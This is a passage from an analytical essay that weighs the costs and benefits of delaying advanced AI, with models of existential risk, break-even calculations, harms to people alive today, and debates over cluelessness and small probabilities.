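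Some of these would be useful even if they caused no delay. But a plan that depends on one country or project staying far ahead increases the danger that the leader ends up with too much power. MacAskill therefore prefers plans that divide power within the leading country, among a coalition of democracies or across a global project.

Governments could also keep their options open without delaying AI. MacAskill suggests that new laws and institutions for AI should expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones several years later. A delay to AI adds less value if lawmakers can postpone the irreversible decisions while AI arrives on schedule, and more if AI's arrival would force those decisions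 on them.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom thinks a short pause at the right moment could be valuable, but warns that badly timed or badly designed pauses could do harm. One danger is that a pause changes who builds advanced AI first. In the earlier example, a developer with a four-month lead stopped for 12 months, and its rivals finished first. Its safety work during the pause might then be of little use, because the rivals could have different systems or less interest in safety. A developer that pauses alone avoids this problem if it stops for less time than its lead.

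The same applies to countries. If democracies pause and an autocracy carries on, the autocracy might use advanced AI to dominate them. But MacAskill worries that even a democracy could become autocratic if it raced ahead and alone controlled superintelligence, because its leaders would no longer need its citizens as workers or soldiers. A delay could therefore improve the outcome if it let a dominant country's allies catch up, or worsen it if it let a dictator catch up.

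A pause can also come too early. If people stop and nothing bad happens, they may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to stop again when it matters more. Bostrom adds that failed calls for a pause could discredit the people who made them, or polarise AI so much that governments can no longer write sensible rules.

The rules themselves may be poor. Companies could spend their time on paperwork that makes no system safer. If governments exempt national security, research could move into military programmes, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight. An international ban would need inspectors and penalties, and Bostrom fears that a body strong enough to enforce it everywhere could itself become oppressive. These dangers depend on who orders the pause:

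| Who pauses | Advantage | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer, alone | Needs no new government powers and ends when a rival catches up | The lead may last only a few months |
| One government | Can last longer and cover several companies | Bureaucracy, military exemptions and a pause that lasts too long |
| Most countries, by treaty | With good inspections, leaves few places for work to continue | Secret projects, an oppressive enforcer or a permanent ban |

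Bostrom also describes how a pause could last too long without anyone intending it. Like a swimmer on a cold morning who may always prefer to get in a little later, leaders who are young enough to wait might postpone a launch year after year, and their successors might do the same. He suggests a more limited pause, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

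Supporters of a pause reply that many of these examples describe a pause that fails, and so don't count against one that works. They also point out that governments already control nuclear material without creating a global dictatorship, and that large data centres may be no harder to control. The comparison seems reasonable while advanced AI needs huge data centres, but it would no longer hold if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

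The reply about failed pauses is less convincing, because people can attempt a pause but can't guarantee its success. Suppose a successful pause would raise the chance of a good future by 3 percentage points and a failed one would lower it by 1. An attempt with a 40% chance of success would then raise the chance of a good future by 0.6 points on average, while one with a 20% chance would lower it by 0.2. Some failures would do much less harm than others, so it helps to estimate the harm from each kind separately.

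### The risk of waiting and the risk of the transition

Even a well-run delay exposes the world to other dangers for longer. Economists use the term state risk for danger that builds up over time, such as the danger from nuclear weapons on alert. Transition risk is the danger of taking a particular step, such as launching the first superintelligent system.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model how the speed of technological progress affects both. Start with state risk. Let δ be the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, which depends on the current level of technology. The chance of never suffering one is

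S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ dt.

X is the total risk over time. For example, if civilisation spends 50 years at a stage where the risk is 0.2% a year, and is safe afterwards, X is 0.1 and the chance of survival is about 90.5%. If faster progress cuts the time in danger to 25 years, X falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to about 95.1%.

This remains true even if the next stage is more dangerous, as long as civilisation has to pass through it anyway. Speeding up may seem to make things worse because the risk rises sooner, but it lowers the total. If the risk never falls far enough, X grows without limit and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping forever at a dangerous level also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth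 century again, and if the world were sent back enough times, a standoff would probably end in disaster.

They also argue that growth makes people more willing to pay for safety, because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Risk could therefore rise as technology advances and fall once society is rich enough to control it. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use for pollution. A delay to AI could postpone the wealth that would pay for safety.

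These results do not apply directly to AI, because the simplest one assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up or slows down together, whereas a delay to AI mostly holds back AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks over time as 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, total risk is finite and civilisation can survive. If technology grows like (1 + t)^1.5 while safety improves no faster, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Slowing technology can therefore save civilisation in this model if the slowdown does not also slow improvements in safety.

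The result about wealth also assumes that governments respond well to risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that serious and lasting policy failures could reverse it, and they cite critics who think governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. They add that their argument doesn't count against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth in their model helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

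For transition risk, the effect of speed is less clear. Suppose the yearly risk during a transition is proportional to its speed raised to the power ζ. Going at half the speed doubles the time it takes, so the total risk changes by a factor of

(½)^(ζ − 1).

Halving the speed halves the risk if ζ is 2, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it by about 41% if ζ is ½. Nobody knows ζ for AI. A value above 1 seems plausible if people make more mistakes when many changes happen at once. MacAskill gives the same reason for stretching out the intelligence explosion.

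This argument supports a slower transition, not a later one. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a later version of the paper, quotes its point that merely bringing risky experiments forward does not change their total risk, and the same is true of merely postponing them. Permanently abandoning the experiments would avoid their risk, but the state risk would continue.

In that later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and could easily be high. This is a strong argument against stopping technological growth forever, but a much weaker one against delaying advanced AI by a year, because technology can still grow during that year.

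To compare the two risks for a single delay, let p be the current risk of the transition and p′ the risk after a year of preparation. Let b be the chance that some other catastrophe, which advanced AI would have prevented, happens during that year. Waiting improves the chance of survival if

(1 − b) × (1 − p′) > 1 − p.

If a year of preparation lowers the risk of the transition by a tenth, the results are:

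| Transition risk now | After one year | Highest yearly risk of waiting that is worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.52% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.10% |

When the AI transition is very dangerous, a delay can be worthwhile even if the world faces fairly high danger from other sources in the meantime. As the transition becomes safer, less of that other danger is needed to make waiting a mistake. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year, so nearly all the risk of waiting would have to come from human technology.

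That risk could rise just before advanced AI arrives. Bostrom suggests that systems slightly short of AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons or raise the stakes between great powers enough to start a war. This weakens the case for a long pause then, when safety research would otherwise be most productive. War can also do lasting harm without killing everyone, if it leaves more reckless governments in charge when AI arrives.

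### A checklist for the size and sign of the shift

Answering the following questions combines these considerations into a single estimate of Δ. The example is a one-year delay that governments ask all leading developers to observe, and it assumes a 60% chance of a good future without the delay. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **What would the delay change besides the date?** Name the feature, such as the safety of the first superintelligent systems or who controls them. If there isn't one, Δ is zero.
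2. **How much safety would the time buy?** Consider whether researchers would have strong AI systems to study and use, and how much of the danger they can measure. In the earlier example, a year lowers the risk of catastrophe from 12% to 10.5%. This adds only about 1 point to the chance of a good future, because some futures without a catastrophe aren't good either.
3. **Would institutions use the time?** Look for particular laws or agreements that people could finish within the year. Here they add 0.4 points.
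4. **Who would gain ground?** Estimate the chance that a less careful developer or an autocracy takes the lead, and how much worse that would be. Here this subtracts 0.6 points.
5. **How else could the attempt fail?** Include wasted political support, poor rules, military exemptions and a ban that never ends. Here they subtract 0.3 points.
6. **What other dangers would continue?** Count only those that advanced AI would reduce. A 0.2% chance of another catastrophe subtracts about 0.1 points, since 60% of the futures it destroys would have been good.
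7. **Would the futures have become alike anyway?** If different groups would eventually reach the same values, reduce the items about who is in control. Don't make the same reduction again when estimating persistence.
8. **Does the sign survive reasonable changes?** The example adds up to +0.4 points. If the harm from rivals is 1.2 points instead of 0.6, the total becomes −0.2. Someone who can't choose between those two figures doesn't yet know whether the delay makes a good future more likely.

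## Combining the estimates and judging the moral cost

To be worth the lost time, a one-year delay must raise the chance of a good future by somewhere between one in a million and nearly three percentage points, depending on which reasonable-looking assumptions we use. The effect on people alive today needs a separate calculation, which can support the opposite conclusion about whether to delay.

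### The break-even shift

Suppose advanced AI would add A units of value a year (99 in the standard example). By Ord's formula for a fixed end, a delay of d years loses A × d. If the delay also raises the probability of the better future by Δ, it gains

Δ × s × A × L,

where s is the gap between the better and worse futures as a fraction of A, and L is the expected duration of that gap in years. (Earlier examples measured s against the good future's full 100 units a year, which changes the results by only 1%.) If we set the gain equal to the loss, A cancels, and the break-even shift is

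Δ* = d / (s × L).

Because A cancels, two people can disagree about how much AI would improve the world and still agree on the break-even shift. If AI would do less good, both the loss from waiting for it and the gain from making a good outcome more likely are smaller.

| Delay | Gap s | How long the difference lasts | L in years | Break-even shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | Permanent | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |
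| 1 year | 0.25 | Permanent | 1,000,000 | 4 in a million |
| 1 year | 1 | 1% chance of permanent, otherwise a half-life of 100 years | 10,100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 year | 1 | Half-life of 100 years | 144 | 0.69 percentage points |
| 1 year | 0.25 | Half-life of 100 years | 144 | 2.8 percentage points |
| 10 years | 1 | Half-life of 100 years | 144 | 6.9 percentage points |

These figures are somewhat too high if the good future isn't certain. If there is a 60% chance of a good future and the world is otherwise empty, a one-year delay loses about 59 units on average instead of 99, because delaying an empty world loses nothing. The break-even shift in the top row then falls to about 0.6 in a million. It roughly halves if the date civilisation ends is as likely to move with progress as to stay fixed. It falls about fiftyfold if the world makes up the lost time when value per year has reached only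 3.

### Which estimate matters most

Lowering s from 1 to 0.25 multiplies the break-even shift by four, and lengthening the delay from one year to ten multiplies it by ten. Replacing a permanent difference with one that has a half-life of a century multiplies the break-even shift by about 7,000. Work on whether a delay is worth the lost time should therefore focus most on persistence.

A low break-even shift doesn't show that a delay is worthwhile, because the delay might make a good future less likely. The one-year delay in the checklist example raised the chance of a good future by 0.4 points on one estimate of the harm from rivals, and lowered it by 0.2 points on another. With s = 1, the total change in value, including the 99 units of lost time, is:

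| Effect on the chance of a good future | Half-life of 100 years | 1% chance of permanence | Permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 points | −41 | +3,900 | +400,000 |
| None | −99 | −99 | −99 |
| −0.2 points | −128 | −2,100 | −200,000 |

If the delay's effects on the future fade within a century or two, this delay is a loss even on the favourable estimate. If they are permanent, the lost time hardly matters, but a delay that backfires does harm on the same scale as the good a successful one does. Anyone who dismisses the lost time because the future is so long should therefore be equally worried that a delay could make that future worse.

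How confident someone must be that a delay helps depends on how long the difference lasts. Suppose a one-year delay will shift the odds by one percentage point, but we don't know in which direction. If the difference is permanent and s is 1, the delay is worthwhile on average when the chance that it helps is above 50.005%. With a half-life of 100 years, that chance has to be above about 85%. The first threshold is barely above even odds, but nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish a 50.01% chance from a 49.99% chance.

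The size of the possible shift also depends on how much danger there is. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Barnett's essay, puts the probability of human extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million. If extinction were the only danger and this guess were right, no one-year delay could make up for the time lost, on the table's figures. Even removing the whole risk would achieve only a tenth of the smallest shift in the table.

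### A separate calculation for people alive today

Based on the earlier count of deaths, a one-year delay breaks even for people alive today if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that AI would have prevented every death. If it would have prevented a tenth of them, the break-even reduction is 0.075 points. For a ten-year delay, both figures are about ten times as high.

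The fall in risk needed to make a delay worthwhile for living people differs from the long-run shift in the table. A delay that leads to better protections for digital minds could raise the chance of a good future without making anyone alive today safer. Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If it would kill half of humanity on average, the required fall in risk doubles to 1.5 points. But the long-run shift wouldn't change if the survivors had permanently lost any say over the future.

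The share of deaths that AI would prevent is also linked to how dangerous it is. Barnett observes that nearly every story about AI causing human extinction involves extraordinarily capable systems, which could also cure ageing. Someone who fears AI because it will be so powerful should therefore expect more deaths from a delay than someone who expects little from AI. This link covers what AI would be able to do but not how it would use that ability. One of Barnett's readers replied that curing ageing is a narrow target, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of many large-scale goals.

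The two calculations can recommend very different launch dates. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger of other catastrophes during the wait. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best moment comes when safety is improving at the same proportional rate as the background danger accumulates. In symbols, if p is the risk from launching, r the rate at which it falls and h the yearly chance of another existential catastrophe, people should launch when

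r × p = h × (1 − p).

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and h is 0.1%. People should then wait about 29 years, until the risk is below 1%. Bostrom's simplest timing model for people alive today has almost the same form, but it replaces h with an individual death rate of 2.5% a year. Under that model, people should wait eight months and launch at a risk of about 19%.

Binder finds it worrying that people who care mainly about their own survival have reason to accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should. Better safety techniques could then fail to reduce existential risk, because such people might respond by launching AI sooner.

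People alive today sometimes have less reason to hurry than a long-run view would suggest. Suppose AI systems will take over from humans within a couple of centuries whatever anyone does, so that the effect of preventing an early takeover has a half-life of 100 years. A one-year delay must then lower the risk of a deadly takeover by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile in the long run. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the same delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers that risk by just 0.075 points.

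### Who bears the cost

If AI would raise value quickly, nearly all of the timing loss falls on people alive around the time when it would otherwise have arrived. A delay also changes who is born, since people meet and have children at different times, so most people in the distant future can't say that the delay left *them* worse off. Without it, they would never have existed. (Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.)

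By contrast, an 85-year-old who dies a month before a cure arrives has lost something they would otherwise have had. They may have a complaint even if the delay was right overall, just as a homeowner may when the state knocks down their house to build a necessary railway. The state can pay the homeowner, but nobody can compensate people who died waiting. At most, governments could spend more on medicine for the old and sick during the delay, or give them early access to treatments.

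The strength of the complaint depends partly on who causes the delay. A company that chooses not to train a new model has declined to help, and few people think it owes everyone its fastest possible work. A government that bans training stops others from helping, which looks more like holding back a surgeon. Barnett stresses this difference and favours a presumption of liberty, arguing that caution across a whole society requires coercion and so isn't a neutral default. Defenders of a ban can reply that the surgeon is operating on everyone, including those who refused, which is close to Haggstrom's objection about consent.

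The burden of a delay also depends on who would have received the benefits. Bostrom suggests that citizens of the leading country might gain more from AI than others, and that participants in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory. If treatments would have reached poor countries twenty years after rich ones, a one-year delay harms patients in rich countries first, but it also harms patients in poor countries if every later step slips by a year. Policies with other aims can impose the same burdens. Bostrom's examples include limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers.

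Changing the long-run future mostly affects people who don't exist yet and can't be identified. Whether the change is a cost depends on how much better or worse it makes that future. A delay can both change the long-run future and take years from people alive today, and we don't have to trade off those two effects at a single rate. For example, someone might accept a small loss to living people for a large long-run gain, but refuse to impose millions of deaths for any long-run gain that rests on guesswork.

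### Setting aside effects that nobody can predict

Barnett recommends judging AI policy mainly by its effects over the coming decades, because we can't predict its later effects. Almost nobody would support a disastrous war because someone calculated that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thinks people reject such arguments because they recognise the limits of prediction, not because they are impatient or don't care about future generations.

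Grilo agrees, and adds that our ability to predict probably depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, forecasts that would otherwise hold for decades might hold only for years. Similarly, a difference with a half-life of a century at today's pace might have a half-life of ten years after AI, which would raise the break-even shift for a one-year delay from 0.69 to 6.9 percentage points.

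David Denkenberger objected in the comments that Barnett's argument works only if futures run by AI and by humans have almost exactly the same value. Otherwise, even a tiny difference, multiplied across the universe, outweighs eight billion lives. Barnett replied that the objection assumes that preventing a takeover now would secure human control for billions of years. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover only delays that loss. Denkenberger answered that the stakes remain astronomical even if eventual loss of control is 99% or 99.9999999% likely.

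In the break-even formula, a 1% chance of permanently keeping control of the standard million-year future adds 10,000 years to L, which makes the break-even shift tiny. A one-in-a-billion chance adds about nine hours. Denkenberger's second figure therefore matters only if the future is vastly larger than in the standard example, and the argument then depends on very small probabilities of enormous value.

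Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett claims not to know the long-run harms but treats the medical benefits as reliable. GLP-1 drugs, now widely used against obesity, took about half a century to develop, and Guthmann expects that even drugs AI invented instantly would need at least seven years for approval. Uncertainty should therefore reduce our confidence in predictions about both medicine and the far future, though less for medicine, since we know a good deal about drug approval and almost nothing about the year 500,000.

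### When neither option comes out ahead

Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean having no basis for judging whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall. A fair coin toss is different because we know each side has a 50% chance. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) represents cluelessness with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. One option is better than another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the range, and better on some.

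They illustrate this with a choice between two charities. One provides malaria nets, which give a child 10 units of benefit, and the other grants a seriously ill child a wish, which gives 1 unit. But saving lives might affect population growth, and therefore the chance that future people exhaust their resources. That chance is 30% after the wish and anywhere from 30% to 80% after the nets. If exhausting resources is worth −100 and not exhausting them is worth 50, the expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets. Neither charity is better, even though the nets do ten times as much good for the child.

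A delay to AI has the same structure if its effect on the chance of a good future could be anything from −0.2 to +0.4 points and we have no grounds for choosing a figure. If the difference is permanent, the delay is worth somewhere between −200,000 and +400,000 units, and the 99 units of lost time are too few to determine whether it is good or bad overall.

Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket" the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In the "bottom-up" version, we set aside each beneficiary for whom we can't tell which option is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. In the "top-down" version, we look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which we can tell which option is better overall. They prefer the top-down version because the bottom-up one can lead us to choose an option that is worse in every possible state of the world. Both versions can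 rank three options in a circle, but they argue that someone who plans ahead can avoid being drained of money through a series of trades. They conclude that bracketing generally favours helping people in the near future.

For AI, bottom-up bracketing would seem to base the decision on the effects on people alive today, but we might be clueless about those too. Suppose AI would prevent all deaths, and a one-year delay could do anything from raising the risk of a deadly catastrophe by 1 percentage point to lowering it by 2. The delay is clearly bad for an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying that year, but we can't tell whether it is bad for a 20-year-old. Bottom-up bracketing would then set aside the 20-year-old and base the decision on the old, although the young have the most years to lose in a catastrophe. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends the approach by arguing that individual people are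 the basic source of altruistic reasons, so we should assess each person's whole prospects before adding anything up. That idea is attractive, but it seems wrong to leave the young out of the calculation just because we are uncertain what will happen to them.

A commenter on the forum version of *Bracketing Cluelessness* warns that people who bracket may never learn about the subjects they set aside. Someone willing to guess at long-run effects has a reason to investigate them and improve the guess.

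Other critics deny that we are clueless. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Kollin and colleagues quote, think that even the lowest estimate in any reasonable range implies that work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident, because attempts to prevent catastrophes can cause them. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of, and there is no principled way to assign them probabilities.

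*The Train to Arbitraryland* replies that it is unclear when we can trust a best guess and when we are clueless. People often act sensibly without knowing every possibility, so defenders of cluelessness need to explain why we can never trust a best guess when deciding what is good for the whole world.

Changing the decision rule may not help either. Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*, has used an AI pause as an example in which neither pausing nor continuing is justified over the other. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* responds by comparing the worst outcome of each choice. Without a pause, developers might deploy a misaligned system before anyone notices the problem. With a pause, reckless developers might do the same, and everyone else might release their stored-up advances at once when it ends. The post concludes that these outcomes are equally bad, so its rule also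 produces a tie.

A tie doesn't make every choice acceptable. *Cluelessness* points out that even if we can't act on the impartial good, we can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. For example, a government could refuse to let a company expose people to a serious risk without their consent, whatever the effects in a million years.

Cluelessness is a stronger objection to delay in general than to a particular proposal. In the worked example, the range from −0.2 to +0.4 points came from one disagreement about how much harm rivals would do by gaining ground. Inspectors could reduce that disagreement by checking whether rivals had stopped. They couldn't do much about dangers that nobody has imagined, so how clueless we are depends on how much weight those dangers deserve.

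### Small probabilities of vast value

Some people, including Tarsney, are uneasy about basing decisions on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit. Whether this is a problem for a delay depends on which probability is small. A 60% chance of a good future isn't tiny, and neither is a shift of 0.4 percentage points. But if the argument for the delay rests on a shift of two in a million, or on a one-in-a-billion chance that the difference lasts, refusing to act on it seems reasonable.

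This reluctance is difficult to turn into a rule. Suppose a government ignores any shift smaller than 1 in 10,000. A one-year delay that shifts the odds by 0.4 percentage points is well above that threshold. But if the government decides one day at a time, each day contributes only about 1 in 100,000, so it would ignore every day and never delay. People also have good reason to wear a seat belt on a short drive, although the chance of dying on that drive is far below one in a million. Kollin and colleagues note that ignoring small probabilities can lead to circular rankings and to choosing options that are worse in every possible state. These problems are a reason to avoid a strict cut-off, but they don't oblige anyone to accept a conclusion that rests on the largest imaginable future.

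### Dividing weight between moral views

Many people give some weight to both the interests of living people and the long-run future, but are unsure how the two compare. One method is to put both views on a common scale and average them. In the standard example, one unit is the value the present produces in a year, or about 8 billion years of life. If a one-year delay means that 60 million people each lose 1,400 years of life, the loss is about 10 units at today's quality of life. A permanent shift of one percentage point is worth about 1 million units. With a weight of only 1% on the long-run view, that shift still counts as 10,000 units, about a thousand times the loss to living people. Averaging therefore lets the long-run view largely determine the result even when its weight is as small as 1%.

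To prevent this, people can give each view a share of influence over the decision instead of a share of the total value, much as parties in a coalition bargain over policy. Advocates for living people might accept a pause if it exempts medical tools and comes late, when a few months of safety research achieve the most. If the exempted tools can prevent nine-tenths of the deaths that advanced AI would have prevented, the reduction in risk needed to make the pause worthwhile for living people falls from 0.75 points to 0.075. Both sides could then support a delay that one of them would otherwise reject. However, the outcome depends on how much influence each view starts with, and there is no agreed way to set that.

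Another approach is bracketing, which Kollin and colleagues suggest might also apply to uncertainty between moral theories. Someone who could not tell whether a delay was good or bad on the long-run view would then rely on the views where they could tell. But they may be unable to tell because they lack evidence, and it seems odd to stop caring about the far future just when it is hardest to judge.

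### Ending a delay and undoing a lock-in

Supporters of delay often argue that when we are unsure, we should prefer the mistake we can correct. If a pause turns out to be pointless, governments can end it and developers can resume work, having lost a year, but nobody can undo a launch that leads to a permanent dictatorship.

The argument is sound but incomplete. The option to wait is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. A delay is also irreversible for everyone who dies during it, and it may use up opportunities that can't be recovered, such as a careful developer's lead over competitors.

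Barnett is sceptical of any general rule to slow down before momentous events, and knows of no historical case that clearly vindicated one. Barnett doubts, for example, that humanity would have been better off if Britain had industrialised far more cautiously. Delay has worked well in smaller cases. In the early 1960s, American regulators held back the sedative thalidomide while they asked for more evidence of safety, and the country avoided most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere. But thalidomide had many substitutes, so people lost little by waiting for it.

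Bostrom warns that restrictions can also become permanent. He thinks this is less likely if officials impose a pause for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. Competition between developers would probably end most pauses eventually, so he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion over timing.

If the chance of a good future is 60%, each percentage point of probability that a pause never ends lowers that chance by 0.6 points. An extra 0.7% chance of a permanent ban would therefore cancel a gain of 0.4 points. But we should judge how long a ban would last by the same standard we apply to other human institutions. A ban with a half-life of 100 years would last 144 years on average, and a 1% chance of such a ban loses about 143 units, only slightly more than a one-year delay. Lasting a million years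 seems harder for a ban, which would have no advanced AI to enforce it, than for a regime that has AI. The greater danger may be that civilisation ends for some other reason while the ban is in force.

### Common mistakes

Four mistakes appear often in arguments about delay, on both sides:

- Comparing late with never. A sign of this mistake is that the claimed cost of a one-year pause would be the same if the pause lasted a month.
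- Assuming permanence on one side only. A supporter of delay might treat an AI takeover as permanent but assume that governments will lift a ban on time. An opponent might say that any gain in safety will fade, while counting on people to enjoy the medical benefits for 1,400 years. It helps to write down a duration for every cost and benefit and ask what justifies the differences.
- Fixing the sign in advance. If somebody calls a policy a "safety pause" and estimates only how much safety it adds, nothing in the calculation can ever count against it. Assuming that a pause does nothing except help rivals is the same mistake in reverse.
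- Calling the cost negligible without saying to whom. A percentage with no group attached to it usually hides who would lose.
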